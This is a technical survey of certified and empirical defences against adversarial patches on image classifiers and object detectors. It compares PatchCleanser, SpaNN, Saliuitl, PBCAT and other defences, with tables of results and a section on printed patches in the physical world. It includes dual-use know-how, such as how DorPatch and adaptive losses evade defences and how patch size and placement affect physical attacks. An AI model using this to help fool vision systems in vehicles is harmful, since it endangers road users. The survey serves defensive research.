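PatchCleanser masks one part of the image at a time until a mask covers the whole patch. For a 32 by 32 patch on a 224 by 224 image, it uses 36 masks of 64 by 64 pixels, arranged in a 6 by 6 grid. Neighbouring masks overlap enough that at least one covers the whole patch, wherever it is.

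The defence doesn't know which mask that is, so it looks for a label that survives further masking:

1. It classifies the image 36 times, with a different mask each time. If all the labels agree, it returns that label.
2. Otherwise, it takes each mask that gave a minority label and adds each of the 36 masks to it in turn. If all 36 new labels agree with the minority label, it returns that label.
3. If no minority label passes this test, it returns the majority label.

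Xiang and colleagues prove that the result is correct for any patch of the stated size if the classifier labels the clean image correctly under every possible pair of masks. The proof follows what happens to the mask that covers the patch, which we can call the covering mask:

- In the first round, the covering mask removes every pixel that the attacker changed, so it gives the correct label. The 36 labels therefore can't all agree on a wrong one.
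- If another mask gives a wrong minority label, the second round adds the covering mask to it. No changed pixel is then left, the label becomes correct, and the defence rejects the wrong label because the second-round labels disagree.
- If the majority label is wrong, the covering mask's label is in the minority. Its second round contains only clean images under two masks, which the classifier labels correctly, so the defence returns the correct label.

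A developer can therefore certify an image using only the clean photograph under every pair of masks, without a patch. With 36 masks, there are $36\times37/2=666$ pairs, including each mask paired with itself.

Using a vision transformer, the masking defence PatchCleanser certified 62.1% of ImageNet photographs against one square patch covering 2% of the image, and it classified 83.9% of clean images correctly. An earlier voting defence certified 14.0% and classified 44.4% of clean images correctly. Later voting methods that use transformers do better, but *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* still ranks masking ahead for ordinary single-label predictions.

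### What a second patch costs

If two patches are far apart, none of the 36 masks covers both. Every first-round image then still contains attacker pixels, so the images may all get the same wrong label, and the first step of the proof fails.

Treating each pair of masks as one combined mask repairs the proof. The 36 masks form 666 combined masks, again counting each mask paired with itself, and at least one of these hides both patches. The rest of the proof then works as before, but the developer has to check all $666\times667/2=222{,}111$ pairs of combined masks.

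Xiang and colleagues state the same requirement more simply. For $K$ patches, the classifier must be correct under all combinations of $2K$ masks, which is four masks for two patches. The count of 222,111 includes many duplicates, because combining masks A and B with C and D hides the same pixels as combining A and C with B and D. Without duplicates, there are 66,711 masked images to check.

The next table gives these numbers for up to three patches. The times assume 16.7 milliseconds per image, which Xiang and colleagues measured for the transformer when it processed one image at a time.

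| Patches allowed | First round, in use | Time | Images to check for a certificate | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 36 | 0.6 seconds | 666 | 11 seconds |
| Two | 666 | 11 seconds | 66,711 | 19 minutes |
| Three | 7,806 | 2 minutes | 2,391,495 | 11 hours |

Processing many images in parallel would shorten all the times. Certification is also a one-off test that can stop at the first wrong label. The first round is the greater obstacle in practice, because the defence has to run it on every image it receives, and even 11 seconds is too slow for a moving car.

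An attacked image also needs the second round of masking. Xiang and colleagues describe a variant in which masks with different labels compete in pairs. This makes the number of classifications grow in proportion to the number of masks rather than its square, but slightly lowers accuracy on clean images. *CertMask* uses only one round of masking. With either method, the number of combined masks still grows with each additional patch.

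A second patch also reduces the number of images the defence can certify. Xiang and colleagues tested this on 500 images from each of three datasets, and included a comparison of one patch with two patches of the same total area.

| Patches the attacker may use | ImageNet | ImageNette | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One square, 1% of the image | 68.2% | 96.6% | 92.6% |
| One square, 2% | 63.2% | 95.6% | 91.2% |
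| Two squares, 1% each | 45.8% | 89.2% | 76.6% |

On ImageNet, doubling the area of a single patch lowered certified accuracy by 5 percentage points, while adding a second patch of the original size lowered it by 22. In a separate test, a single patch had to cover about 8% of the image before certified accuracy fell to a similar level (46.1%). Two small patches therefore reduce the accuracy this proof can certify about as much as one patch with four times their total area.

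The size of the masks probably explains much of the difference. A mask must be larger than the patch because it must also cover the positions between itself and the next mask. With 36 masks, each must be 64 pixels wide for a patch covering 2% of the image, and about 55 pixels wide for one covering 1%. Two of the larger masks hide up to 16% of the image, but four of the smaller ones hide up to 24%. Four masks can also hide several parts of an object at once, such as a dog's head and its legs.

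These results show that a single-patch certificate can greatly overstate what the same method can guarantee against two patches. They don't show that two patches are the stronger attack, because they measure how often a classifier still recognises an object under four masks, which can be tested without making a patch.

### A window that wraps around the image

Li and colleagues found a way to mask two patches that needs much less computation, though it provides only certified detection. A single large mask covering both patches would have to cover the entire image if they were in opposite corners, so Li and colleagues treat the left and right edges of the image as joined, and the top and bottom edges as well. A window that leaves the image on the right then continues on the left.

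Their vision transformer works on a 14 by 14 grid of 16-pixel squares. On a ring of 14 squares, the starting points of two patches are never more than 7 squares apart, measured the shorter way round, so a window 7 squares longer than one patch can cover both. The same holds vertically. If each patch touches at most $a$ squares in each direction, a window of $a+7$ by $a+7$ squares can therefore always cover both.

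A 16-pixel patch can overlap two squares in each direction if it isn't aligned with the grid. A window that covers two such patches is then 9 by 9 squares and hides 81 of the 196 squares, or 41% of the image. For two 32-pixel patches, the window is 10 by 10 squares and hides 51%. A window for just one patch would hide 2% of the image if the patch were 16 pixels wide and 5% if it were 32.

The defence classifies the image once for each of the 196 possible windows and raises a warning unless all the labels match. Suppose every label is "dog" for the clean image. Wherever the attacker puts the two patches, at least one window hides both, and the label for that window is still "dog". The attacker can trigger the warning by changing some of the labels, but can't change all 196 to a different label.

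This takes 196 classifications instead of tens of thousands. But the classifier has to recognise the object with about half the image hidden. If it fails for even one window, the defence raises a false alarm on the clean image, and the image gets no certificate. The same geometric argument would work for more patches, but the window grows quickly. It would hide 62% of the image for three 16-pixel patches and 73% for four.

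Detection is also a weaker guarantee than recovery. An attacker who only wants to disrupt a system can keep triggering warnings, and Xiang and colleagues point out that this could disable a self-driving car with no human driver to take over. But a detection guarantee is easier to prove. Against one patch covering 2% of the image, they certified up to 74.3% of ImageNet photographs for detection, compared with 62.1% for recovery.

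*Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) extends certified detection to images that the classifier gets wrong or whose masked versions receive different labels. Covering the second kind of image would be especially useful against two patches, since large windows make different labels more likely.

### Several objects, several labels

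*ObjectSeeker*, a defence for object detectors by Xiang and colleagues, uses a simpler kind of mask. It draws vertical and horizontal lines across the image, hides everything on one side of a line, and runs the detector on what remains. If a patch is to the left of a pedestrian, some vertical line usually separates the two, and hiding the left side removes the patch but not the pedestrian. It then combines the boxes from all the masked images and removes duplicates. It certifies each object separately, so one image can contain both certified and uncertified pedestrians.

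One patch on each side of the pedestrian defeats this arrangement, because hiding either side leaves the patch on the other side visible. Horizontal lines don't help if both patches are at the pedestrian's height. The defence would have to hide two sides at once, which takes many more runs of the detector. For example, ten vertical and ten horizontal lines give 40 masks but up to 780 pairs, and the detector has to run once for each pair.

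*DetectorGuard* offers certified detection instead. It separately checks parts of the image for objects and raises an alert if it finds one where the detector reported nothing. An attacker can't hide a certified object without causing an alert, provided the patches stay within the threat model.

A similar problem arises with classifiers that return several labels for one image, such as "person" and "bicycle". *PatchDEMUX* (Jacob, Xiang and Mittal, 2025) certifies each label as a separate yes-or-no question, using any existing certified defence. If the attacker has only one patch, an additional procedure gives a stronger guarantee, presumably because one patch can't be in the best position to attack both labels at once. An attacker with two patches could use one for each label.

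### Patterns outside the assumption

*DorPatch*, an attack by He and colleagues, violates the assumption that a patch stays within one bounded region. Its pattern consists of many small pieces spread over the image, and it keeps working when a mask hides some of them. No single mask can remove the whole pattern, so the conditions of PatchCleanser's theorem aren't met, and the theorem, though still true, offers no protection against this attack.

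They tested PatchCleanser on 1,000 ImageNet photographs that the classifier had labelled correctly. The table compares three attacks that each change 12% of the image. RP2 is an older attack that uses scattered stickers. The ranges cover three versions of the defence, with masks designed for patches of 3%, 6% and 12% of the image.

| Attack | Accuracy, no defence | Accuracy with PatchCleanser | Wrong label passes the certification check |
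|---|---|---|---|
| One patch (Karmon and colleagues) | 0.0% | 76.2–81.6% | 0.0% |
| RP2 | 0.0% | 16.7–22.2% | 0.8–5.5% |
| DorPatch | 0.8% | 1.0% | 75.8–87.1% |

With only 3% of the image changed, DorPatch lowered accuracy with the defence to about 10%. Scattering the pieces was not enough by itself. When He and colleagues removed the part of their method that makes the pattern withstand masking, accuracy rose to between 87% and 90%. The first row also shows that a defence can work outside its certified guarantee, since masks designed for a 3% patch still restored accuracy to 76.2% against a single 12% patch.

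The last column is less alarming than it looks. He and colleagues ran the certification check on each attacked photograph using the classifier's wrong label instead of the correct one. In most cases all the masked versions agreed on that label, so the photograph passed. This shows that no further single patch of the stated size could change the wrong label, which is true but useless. The danger is that an operator might take a passed check as proof that the label is correct. Xiang and colleagues had restricted certification to labelled images, which excludes this use. *MRCert* (2026) addresses the related problem of certifying images after deployment, when they may already carry a patch.

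Using two masks at once helped little. Against the 3% pattern, accuracy rose from about 10% to 16%, and against a 9% pattern it stayed below 4%. He and colleagues ran only the first round of this version, because they thought the second would take too much computation for a whole dataset. This is not a fair test of a two-patch certificate, since their pattern can have far more than two pieces. The smallest piece is 7 by 7 pixels, so a 3% budget allows about 30. A proof against 30 separate patches would require checking combinations of up to 60 masks, and PatchCleanser's 36 masks already cover the entire image.

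He and colleagues conclude that attacks like theirs can evade all certified defences that assume a bounded patch. They suggest training classifiers on the patterns these attacks produce, which they expect to be effective but to need a lot of computation. Existing forms of adversarial training helped only when the pattern changed a small share of the image. When it changed 1.5% of the image, a CIFAR-10 classifier trained on images with adversarial rectangles kept 64.7% accuracy, compared with 11.9% for an ordinary classifier. When it changed 12%, the trained classifier's accuracy was only 0.9%.

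One proposed defense for traffic signs that contain words is to compare the classifier's answer with the output of a separate text reader. In other cases, the recommendation is to prevent attackers from obtaining the model. That would reduce the risk but not remove it, because patterns that covered 6% of the image and were made for one network still fooled a different network 45.3% of the time.

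## Do defences that find and remove patches cope with several?

Some defences that find and remove patches cope with several. On ImageNet, one empirical defence recognised attacked images about equally well with one, two and four patches, and another did better as the number rose. A third was the best of all against one patch but little better than guessing against four. None of these defences has a proof of robustness, so the results hold only for the attacks tested. The tests also have a large gap, because the adaptive attacks on the two defences designed for several patches used only one patch.

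### Four signs of a patch

Empirical defences look for a property that distinguishes a patch from the rest of the image. Byrd Victorica and colleagues describe four such defences, each relying on a different property.

Jedi looks for high entropy, which measures how unpredictable the pixel values in a region are. If a share $p_v$ of the pixels has the value $v$, the entropy is

$$H=-\sum_v p_v\log_2 p_v$$

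Optimised patches tend to be busy patterns with high entropy, which Jedi uses to locate them. A region of a single colour has an entropy of 0 bits, and one in which 256 values are equally common has 8 bits. Jedi measures entropy in a window that slides across the image, keeps the regions above a threshold that it adjusts to each image, and discards scattered remnants. An autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and rebuilds it, turns the remaining regions into a mask, and Jedi repaints the masked pixels. Nothing in this procedure limits the number of patches, but dividing a patch produces smaller high-entropy regions, and Jedi may discard some of them as remnants.

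Themis looks for strong activations in the network's first convolutional layer. It counts a cell of the feature map as important if its value exceeds a set fraction of the map's maximum. Then it slides a square window over the map and treats any window with enough important cells as a possible patch. It covers these candidates one at a time and checks whether the model's output changes.

Themis relies on there being a single patch in two ways. It needs the patch's maximum size to set its window, and a 16 by 16 pixel patch fills only a quarter of a window made for 32 by 32 pixels, which may be too little for the window to become a candidate. Themis also covers one candidate at a time, which leaves the other patches visible. If three of four patches are enough to keep the label wrong, the output doesn't change and Themis finds nothing.

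NAPGuard is a version of the object detector YOLOv5, retrained to find a single class called "patch", and it can report any number of boxes. PAD makes two maps of the image, one showing areas whose content has little to do with their surroundings and one showing areas that look different from their surroundings. It combines the maps, applies a threshold, and uses the segmentation model Segment Anything to outline the suspicious areas, then blackens them all.

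Jedi, NAPGuard and PAD could therefore handle several patches in principle, but Byrd Victorica and colleagues point out that the defences' developers did not test them with several patches on one object.

### Many thresholds instead of one

Jedi, Themis and PAD all use a threshold to decide what is suspicious, and the best value depends on the model, the images and the attack. An attacker who knows the value can also aim to stay just below it. Byrd Victorica and colleagues designed SpaNN to avoid choosing one:

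1. SpaNN takes the output of an early layer of the model and adds up its channels, which gives a single map of activations.
2. It applies 20 thresholds to this map: 0%, 5%, 10% and so on up to 95% of the map's maximum. Each threshold produces a black-and-white map of the cells that reach it.
3. In each of the 20 maps, the clustering algorithm DBSCAN groups adjacent active cells. It ignores groups of fewer than four.
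4. For each map, SpaNN records the number of active cells, the number of clusters, the average distance between cells in the same cluster, and how much that distance varies between clusters.
5. The results form four curves with 20 points each. A small neural network reads the curves and returns a score between 0 and 1 for whether the image contains a patch.

A simplified example shows why the curves differ. Suppose the values in a clean image are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a patch adds a few cells with values near 4. With the threshold at 25% of the maximum, three quarters of the cells in the clean image are active. In the attacked image, the same 25% is a value of about 1, so only the patch's cells remain active. As the threshold rises, the number of active cells therefore falls early, whether the strong cells are in one place or in four.

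Byrd Victorica and colleagues trained the small network only on clean images and images with one patch, using about 1,000 photographs for ImageNet. They tested SpaNN on successful attacks with up to four patches. To compare it with Jedi and Themis, they converted both into detectors that flag an image whenever masking changes the model's output. The table shows the share of images that each defence correctly identified as clean or attacked.

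| Defence | One patch | Two | Four |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpaNN | 96.7% | 96.6% | 97.3% |
| Themis | 97.7% | 63.9% | 57.8% |
| Jedi | 89.1% | 83.0% | 80.0% |
| NAPGuard | 69.8% | 75.8% | 88.7% |

Half the images were clean, so guessing would score 50%. As its design suggests, Themis lost most of its advantage over guessing when the attacker split the patch in two. Jedi's accuracy fell gradually.

NAPGuard improved, probably because it scores an image by its most suspicious box, so each extra patch gives it another chance to detect the attack. If it never raised a false alarm, an accuracy of 69.8% would mean that it found about 40% of the single patches. With the same 40% chance of finding each of four patches, it would find at least one in 87% of images, and its accuracy would be about 93%. The actual figure is somewhat lower, perhaps because smaller patches are harder to find.

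In object detection, most of the defences detected two patches more easily than one. On Pascal VOC, SpaNN's accuracy rose from 86.1% to 91.2%, NAPGuard's from 56.7% to 65.1%, and even Themis's from 80.5% to 83.5%. Only Jedi and the masking defence ObjectSeeker did worse. The two-patch attack on the detector was weak, so covering either patch may often have been enough for the detector to find the object again. If so, Themis might do worse against a stronger attack.

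SpaNN also recognises attacks that fail to change the output, with an accuracy of 96% to 98% on ImageNet. Jedi scored about 50% on these and Themis about 60%, because covering a patch that has no effect usually doesn't change the output. A failed attack does no direct harm, but an early warning may still help an operator.

### What SpaNN doesn't settle

A detector with high accuracy on a balanced test can still raise many false alarms in use. If SpaNN's errors with one patch were split equally between clean and attacked images, it would wrongly flag 3.3% of clean images. If one image in 1,000 carried a patch, there would be about 33 false alarms for every attacked image. An operator can reduce false alarms by raising the alarm threshold, but the detector will then miss more patches.

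Developers also have to retrain the small network for each setting, which Byrd Victorica and colleagues call SpaNN's main limitation. They tried training it without attacked images, using random numbers in place of the attack curves. With 20 thresholds, this version still scored between 93.7% and 94.6% on ImageNet with one, two or four patches. On Pascal VOC it did much worse, falling from 95.7% to 84.2% on the patch by Thys and colleagues.

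The running time doesn't depend on the number of patches, unlike that of the certified methods. It grows with the number of thresholds, but 10 thresholds give nearly the same accuracy as 20. Clean images, which make up nearly all the images in most systems, take slightly longer than attacked ones because more of their cells are active and need clustering.

### Restoring the right answer

SpaNN only detects patches. *Saliuitl*, by the same three researchers, extends it to restore the model's prediction as well. Saliuitl first uses curves like SpaNN's to check whether an image contains a patch, and leaves the image unchanged if it finds none. Otherwise, at each threshold from highest to lowest, it repaints the pixels under the active clusters using the surrounding pixels, then runs the model again. For a classifier, it stops when the label changes or when it would have to repaint half the image.

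*Saliuitl* measures the benefit of a defence by its recovery rate, the share of successful attacks after which the defence restores the original prediction. It measures the harm by the lost-prediction rate, the share of clean images on which the defence turns a correct prediction into a wrong one. The table gives both rates for ImageNet, with the recovery rate first. The NutNet defence uses an autoencoder trained to rebuild clean images well and everything else badly, and covers the badly rebuilt areas with grey.

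| Defence | One patch | Two | Four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saliuitl | 88.7% / 0.7% | 85.4% / 0.6% | 84.4% / 0.9% |
| NutNet | 90.9% / 6.8% | 90.9% / 9.2% | 90.4% / 9.0% |
| PAD | 88.4% / 20.7% | 86.2% / 20.0% | 82.2% / 19.6% |
| Jedi | 81.0% / 9.9% | 67.5% / 10.8% | 60.3% / 9.2% |
| Themis | 92.9% / 0.4% | 17.9% / 0.5% | 9.5% / 0.7% |

NutNet restores slightly more predictions than Saliuitl, but it loses about ten times as many as Saliuitl on clean images. If 100 of 100,000 images each carried four patches that fooled the model, NutNet would restore correct predictions on six more of those images than Saliuitl, but would lose correct predictions on about 8,100 more clean images.

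Recovery is harder than detection when there are several patches. Finding one patch is enough to raise an alarm, but the defence may have to neutralise nearly all of them to restore the label. With four patches, Jedi still detected attacks with 80% accuracy, but the share of predictions it recovered was only 60%, down from 81% with one patch.

These results use the settings that gave each defence the best trade-off for each number of patches. An operator has to choose one setting without knowing how many patches to expect, so results in use would probably be somewhat worse.

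Saliuitl is much less reliable with object detectors. On INRIA it recovered 59.1% of predictions with one patch and 38.7% with two, although each rate comes from only about 60 successfully attacked images. On Pascal VOC, with over 1,000 such images, the second patch made almost no difference (54.0% with one and 53.8% with two). ObjectSeeker recovered more on both datasets (60.3% with two patches on Pascal VOC), but it reported more duplicate and non-existent objects. Saliuitl did better on mAP, which counts those errors.

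Patch shape seems to matter more than the number of patches. Saliuitl's recovery rate against a single triangular patch on ImageNet was only 50.7%, though this may be due as much to the photographs as to the shape. The triangles fooled the classifier on fewer than one photograph in ten, and those were probably photographs it already found hard. The lost-prediction rate supports this, since it rose to 6.1% on the same photographs without the patch.

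An earlier defence by Sharma and colleagues, designed for several patches, looks for blocks of the image where neighbouring pixels vary unusually strongly and repaints them with a generative network. On a ten-class dataset, two defended classifiers averaged 84.9% accuracy with one patch covering 12% of the image, and 75.2% with four patches of the same total area.

### Eleven defences under the same conditions

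Developers usually test their defences with different attacks, patch sizes and measures from one another, so their results are hard to compare. In *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested 11 defences against 13 attacks on 11 detectors. Their dataset contains 94 patches and 94,000 images.

Without a defence, the attacks lowered the detectors' AP for people to 30.7% on average. NutNet raised it to 76.5%, PAD to 76.1%, NAPGuard to 75.9% and Jedi to only 58.9%. AP varied widely between attacks. In the worst combination of attack and detector, it was 55.8% with NutNet, 41.0% with PAD and 19.0% with Jedi. PAD also takes about 30 seconds per image.

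The ranking depends on what the test measures. NAPGuard was by far the best at marking the exact area of the patch, but NutNet, which was average at this, let the fewest attacks succeed. A defence can break an attack without covering the whole patch, and it can cover part of the person along with the patch. Zheng and colleagues therefore recommend judging a defence by how well the detector finds the attacked objects, not by how well the defence finds the patches. By that standard, the recovery rates in *Saliuitl* are more informative than SpaNN's detection accuracy, which is not yet evidence of protection.

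They also found that defences locate larger patches more accurately but protect less well against them. This suggests that an attacker who divides a patch faces a trade-off, because the pieces are harder to find but each does less damage.

NAPGuard raised AP by 42.6 points against T-SEA patches, but by only 7.8 points against the naturalistic patches of Hu and colleagues and 2.8 points against those of Lin and colleagues. Naturalistic patches seemed to defeat most defences, but much of the difference here arises because they did little damage even without a defence. Undefended detectors had an AP of 73.5% against Hu and colleagues' patches and 71.2% against Lin and colleagues', compared with 36.6% against T-SEA. With NAPGuard, AP was between 74% and 81% against all three.

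However, the defences did fail to find the naturalistic patches. The overlap between the area NAPGuard marked and the actual patch was 77.2% for T-SEA but 10.6% for the patches of Hu and colleagues. A stronger naturalistic patch could therefore be a serious problem.

Earlier work had blamed this failure on fine detail, which was thought to match the surroundings more closely in naturalistic patches. Zheng and colleagues found little difference in fine detail between naturalistic patches and ordinary optimised ones. When they used a network to compare sets of images, the ordinary patches were similar to one another and the naturalistic ones were more distant from them. A defence trained on garish patterns may therefore not detect a patch that looks like a dog.

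If that is right, more varied training examples should help. Zheng and colleagues retrained three defences on their dataset, and AP rose by 15.1 points on average. In one result, AP rose from 4.2% to 71.3% for a patch that was not in the training data. Without that result, the average gain is still large, at 12.5 points.

The benchmark includes a test with one, two and three T-SEA patches, but its main text doesn't say whether the patches are on the same person or whether their total area stays constant. The table shows AP for the detector YOLOv3.

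| Defence | One patch | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.2% | 29.8% | 27.1% |
| NAPGuard | 87.4% | 85.2% | 83.1% |
| NutNet | 87.4% | 84.0% | 82.1% |
| PAD | 86.6% | 80.2% | 81.3% |
| Jedi | 68.4% | 64.2% | 62.4% |

All four defended versions lost between four and six points when the number of patches rose from one to three, and the undefended detector lost five. The extra patches therefore made the attack slightly stronger but did little to weaken the defences. This is weak evidence about an attacker who splits one patch into several on the same person, because the patches may have been on different people.

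### Attackers who know the defence

Most of these results come from patches that nobody had designed to get past the defence. An adaptive attacker includes the defence in the optimisation. To attack SpaNN, Byrd Victorica and colleagues gave the attacker the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_a(p) = (1-\gamma)\,\mathcal{L}(p) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\,[s(\mathcal{A}(x,p))]$$

where $\mathcal{L}(p)$ is the loss for fooling the model, $s$ is SpaNN's score for the attacked image, and $\gamma$ sets how much the attacker cares about escaping detection. They optimised five patches for each of seven values of $\gamma$. Once patches began to escape SpaNN, their success against the undefended detector fell faster than SpaNN's detection rate. The test for Saliuitl gave a similar result.

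Both tests used only the INRIA dataset, with one patch per object. An attacker with several patches could spread the activations more evenly and might escape SpaNN while losing less of the attack's strength. SpaNN counts cells above a threshold and clusters them, and these steps give no useful gradient. An attack that follows gradients needs a smooth substitute for them, and a better substitute could produce a stronger attack.

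The patches optimised against SpaNN also lowered the detection rates of Jedi and Themis, by more than those defences' own papers had reported for adaptive attacks. Part of this drop probably comes from patches that no longer fooled the model, rather than from evasion. Jedi and Themis raise an alarm when covering part of the image changes the model's output, so they don't flag a patch that has no effect on that output.

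Zheng and colleagues found that adaptive attacks could get past many of the defences in their benchmark. SAC, which uses a segmentation network to find patches, was easy to bypass, while PAD was hardly affected. They attribute PAD's resistance to the complexity of the Segment Anything model it uses, which makes useful gradients difficult to compute, and that of DIFFender, which uses a diffusion model, to its randomness. These reasons explain why a particular attack has trouble, but an attacker who searched for a patch by querying the system would not need the gradients.

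### Training the detector itself

Adversarial training changes the model instead of the image, so the attacker has no separate defence to get around. Training looks for weights $\theta$ that minimise the loss under the worst change $\delta$ that a simulated attacker can find:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\,\Big[\max_{\delta}\; L(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y)\Big]$$

where $f_\theta$ is the detector and $y$ lists the true objects.

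*PBCAT* applies this to object detectors. For about half the objects in each training image, it places a square patch at a random position near the object's centre. The position has to vary because otherwise the detector could learn to work out the object's box from the patch. The method divides the patch into 64 smaller squares and changes only the 32 with the largest gradients. It also adds faint noise of up to 4/255 to the whole image. Each gradient computation updates both the detector and the simulated attack, so training takes about as much computation as usual.

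The next table gives AP at an IoU of 0.5 for Faster R-CNN under adaptive attacks. AdvTexture and AdvCaT are patterns for a complete outfit, so they cover most of the person.

| Defence | No attack | Thys and colleagues | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.2% | 37.3% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| NAPGuard | 96.1% | 47.0% | 2.2% | 0.4% |
| Jedi | 92.3% | 64.4% | 2.3% | 0.7% |
| Training on faint noise only | 95.9% | 56.1% | 30.5% | 39.6% |
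| PBCAT | 95.4% | 77.6% | 60.2% | 56.4% |

NAPGuard's 47.0% contrasts with its result in the benchmark, where it kept Faster R-CNN's AP at 85.8% on average against attacks that were not designed to counter it. The two studies used different patches, but much of the difference probably comes from the attacker's knowledge of the defence.

The faint noise was essential. A detector trained only with square patches reached 35.4% AP against the patch by Thys and colleagues, slightly below a detector with no defence. Adding the noise raised this to 72.8%, and choosing the smaller squares by their gradients raised it to 77.6%. (The results for AdvTexture are less certain, since the paper gives 60.2% in two tables and 63.3% in two others for what appears to be the same detector.) Doubling the width of the training patches lowered AP against the patch by Thys and colleagues from 78.3% to 63.4%, perhaps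 because such large patches hide too much of the object for the detector to learn from.

The benefit also varies between detectors. Against the patch by Thys and colleagues, PBCAT raised the AP of FCOS, a one-stage detector, only from 53.9% to 58.0%, but it raised the AP of DN-DETR, a transformer, from 2.4% to 56.3%. With PBCAT, DN-DETR's AP against AdvTexture was still only 16.8%.

None of the attacks in the table uses several separate patches on one person. PBCAT may cope with them, because its training examples contain up to 32 small squares on each object and it held up fairly well against patterns that cover a whole outfit. But the small squares always lie within one larger square, so the detector never trains on one patch at the shoulder and another at the ankle.

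### The cost on small devices

*PatchBlock* (Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence for devices such as cameras and vehicles, which often have little computing power to spare. It runs on the device's main processor while the graphics processor runs the model. PatchBlock divides the image into windows, typically 50 pixels wide, and estimates their mutual information, which is how much information the pixel values in each window give about those in neighbouring windows. Mutual information is unusually high around patches. An outlier-detection algorithm selects the most unusual windows, and PatchBlock simplifies their content, keeping 85% to 90% of the information.

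Against the patch by Brown and colleagues, PatchBlock raised the accuracy of ResNet-50 on ImageNet from 3.0% to 68.7%, compared with 79.5% on clean images. It took 0.07 seconds per image on a powerful laptop and 0.32 seconds on the Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer for robots and cameras. It used about a third as much energy as Jedi.

PatchBlock is still slow compared with the model it protects. Chattopadhyay and colleagues say it takes two to four times as long to run as the model, but in their measurements it takes up to 5.5 times as long. For the larger images used in person detection, it needs about 1.4 seconds per image on the Orin Nano, which is too slow for a moving vehicle.

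The evidence for person detection is also limited. PatchBlock raised the result on INRIA from 14.28% to 92.86%, and the figures were identical on all three devices. Those percentages match 2 and 13 out of 14, so the test may have included very few people.

Chattopadhyay and colleagues acknowledge that adaptive attackers may reduce PatchBlock's robustness, but they don't report testing it against any. An attacker could, for example, add a term to the patch's loss that penalises high mutual information. They also don't report results by number of patches, although they note that one of their datasets has several patches per frame. PatchBlock selects a fixed share of the windows as outliers, however many patches there are, so that share may be too small to cover several patches spread across the image.

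## Do printed patches work against vision systems in use?

Printed patches can fool a detector or classifier that the attacker knows, but there is much less evidence that they defeat complete systems. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), a paper for the 2025 NDSS security conference, tested published attacks on the sign recognition of four car models, and 28 of the 30 combinations failed.

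### From the printed pattern to the model's input

The printer, the lens, the sensor and the camera's image processing can all change a printed patch's pattern, and the system then usually shrinks the image to the model's input size. Wei and colleagues point out in their survey of physical attacks that the camera and changes in distance, angle and lighting make the captured pattern differ from the designed one, which weakens the attack.

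Distance removes detail. A patch of width $W$ at distance $Z$ appears in the image with a width of

$$w=\frac{fW}{Z}$$

pixels, where $f$ is the camera's focal length measured in pixels. A camera that sees an angle of 60 degrees and records images 1,920 pixels wide has an $f$ of about 1,660. The table shows what remains of a patch 40 cm wide, before and after the system shrinks the image to a width of 640 pixels. The last column is for one of four patches with the same total area.

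| Distance | 40 cm patch, camera image | 40 cm patch, resized | 20 cm patch, resized |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 133 pixels | 44 pixels | 22 pixels |
| 20 m | 33 pixels | 11 pixels | 6 pixels |
| 50 m | 13 pixels | 4 pixels | 2 pixels |

*Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* optimises a pattern of 300 by 300 pixels. If that pattern were 40 cm wide and 5 m from the camera, each pixel of the resized image would average about 46 pixels of the pattern. This averaging would remove fine detail and leave only broad areas of colour.

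Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, found that smooth patterns can be stronger even in digital tests. Without a total-variation penalty, which favours smoothness, their patches lowered the detector's objectness scores by 33% on average. With a moderate penalty the drop was about 80%, and with a very large one, which left almost a single flat colour, it was 47%. The penalty probably helped because cars are small in aerial images, so fine detail disappears when the software shrinks the patch to fit. Adding a penalty would normally weaken an attack, because it draws the search away from its main goal.

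A flat patch turned away from the camera by an angle $\theta$ appears $\cos\theta$ times as wide as it does face-on, which is 87% of its full width at 30 degrees and 50% at 60 degrees. Movement also blurs the pattern. If a person carrying the patch walks across the view at 1.5 metres per second, the patch moves 5 cm during an exposure of a thirtieth of a second. At a distance of 5 m, this smears each point over about 17 pixels of the original image.

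Yan and colleagues imitate lighting and noise during optimisation with

$$x_{aug}=\mathrm{clip}(\alpha\,T(x)+\eta,\;0,\;1)$$

where $T$ rotates, rescales or tilts the attacked image $x$, $\alpha$ changes its brightness and $\eta$ is random noise. The clipping shows how strong light can erase a pattern. If $\alpha$ is 1.5, pixel values of 0.7 and 0.9 become 1.05 and 1.35, and both end up as 1. Colours also shift because printers can't reproduce every colour on a screen and cameras process colour differently. Woo and Lee mention earlier work in which differences between cameras strongly affected how reliably an attack worked.

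Cloth folds, so a patch on clothing also changes shape. Hu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Physical-World Semantic Vulnerabilities*, account for this with a thin-plate spline. They move a few control points on the patch by random amounts and bend the rest of the pattern smoothly to fit, much as a thin metal sheet would bend. An arm or a bag may also cover part of the patch.

Attackers prepare for these changes with expectation over transformation, which optimizes a patch across many simulated changes, but the resulting pattern is less well suited to any one view. Wei and colleagues note that it is often unclear how each simulated change affects a patch's robustness.

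### Several patches to place and keep in view

Dividing a patch into smaller ones shortens the distance at which the attack works. By the formula above, a patch half as wide appears the same number of pixels wide at half the distance. If an attack needs each patch to be at least 11 pixels wide in the resized image, the 40 cm patch works up to about 20 m and the four 20 cm patches only up to about 10 m.

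The attacker also has to place every patch correctly. Patches optimised together may depend on the spacing between them, which changes when a wearer bends or a sticker is a few centimetres out of place. Moving each patch separately at random during optimisation would make the set more tolerant of these changes, but would also make an already difficult search harder.

Whether losing a patch matters depends on how much the others can do without it. Suppose that each patch is visible to the camera 90% of the time, independently of the others. A single patch is then visible 90% of the time, and all four patches of a set are visible together only $0.9^4=66\%$ of the time. If any three of the four are enough, the set works

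$$0.9^4+4\times0.9^3\times0.1=95\%$$

of the time. A set that needs every patch is therefore less reliable than one patch, and a set that can spare one is more reliable.

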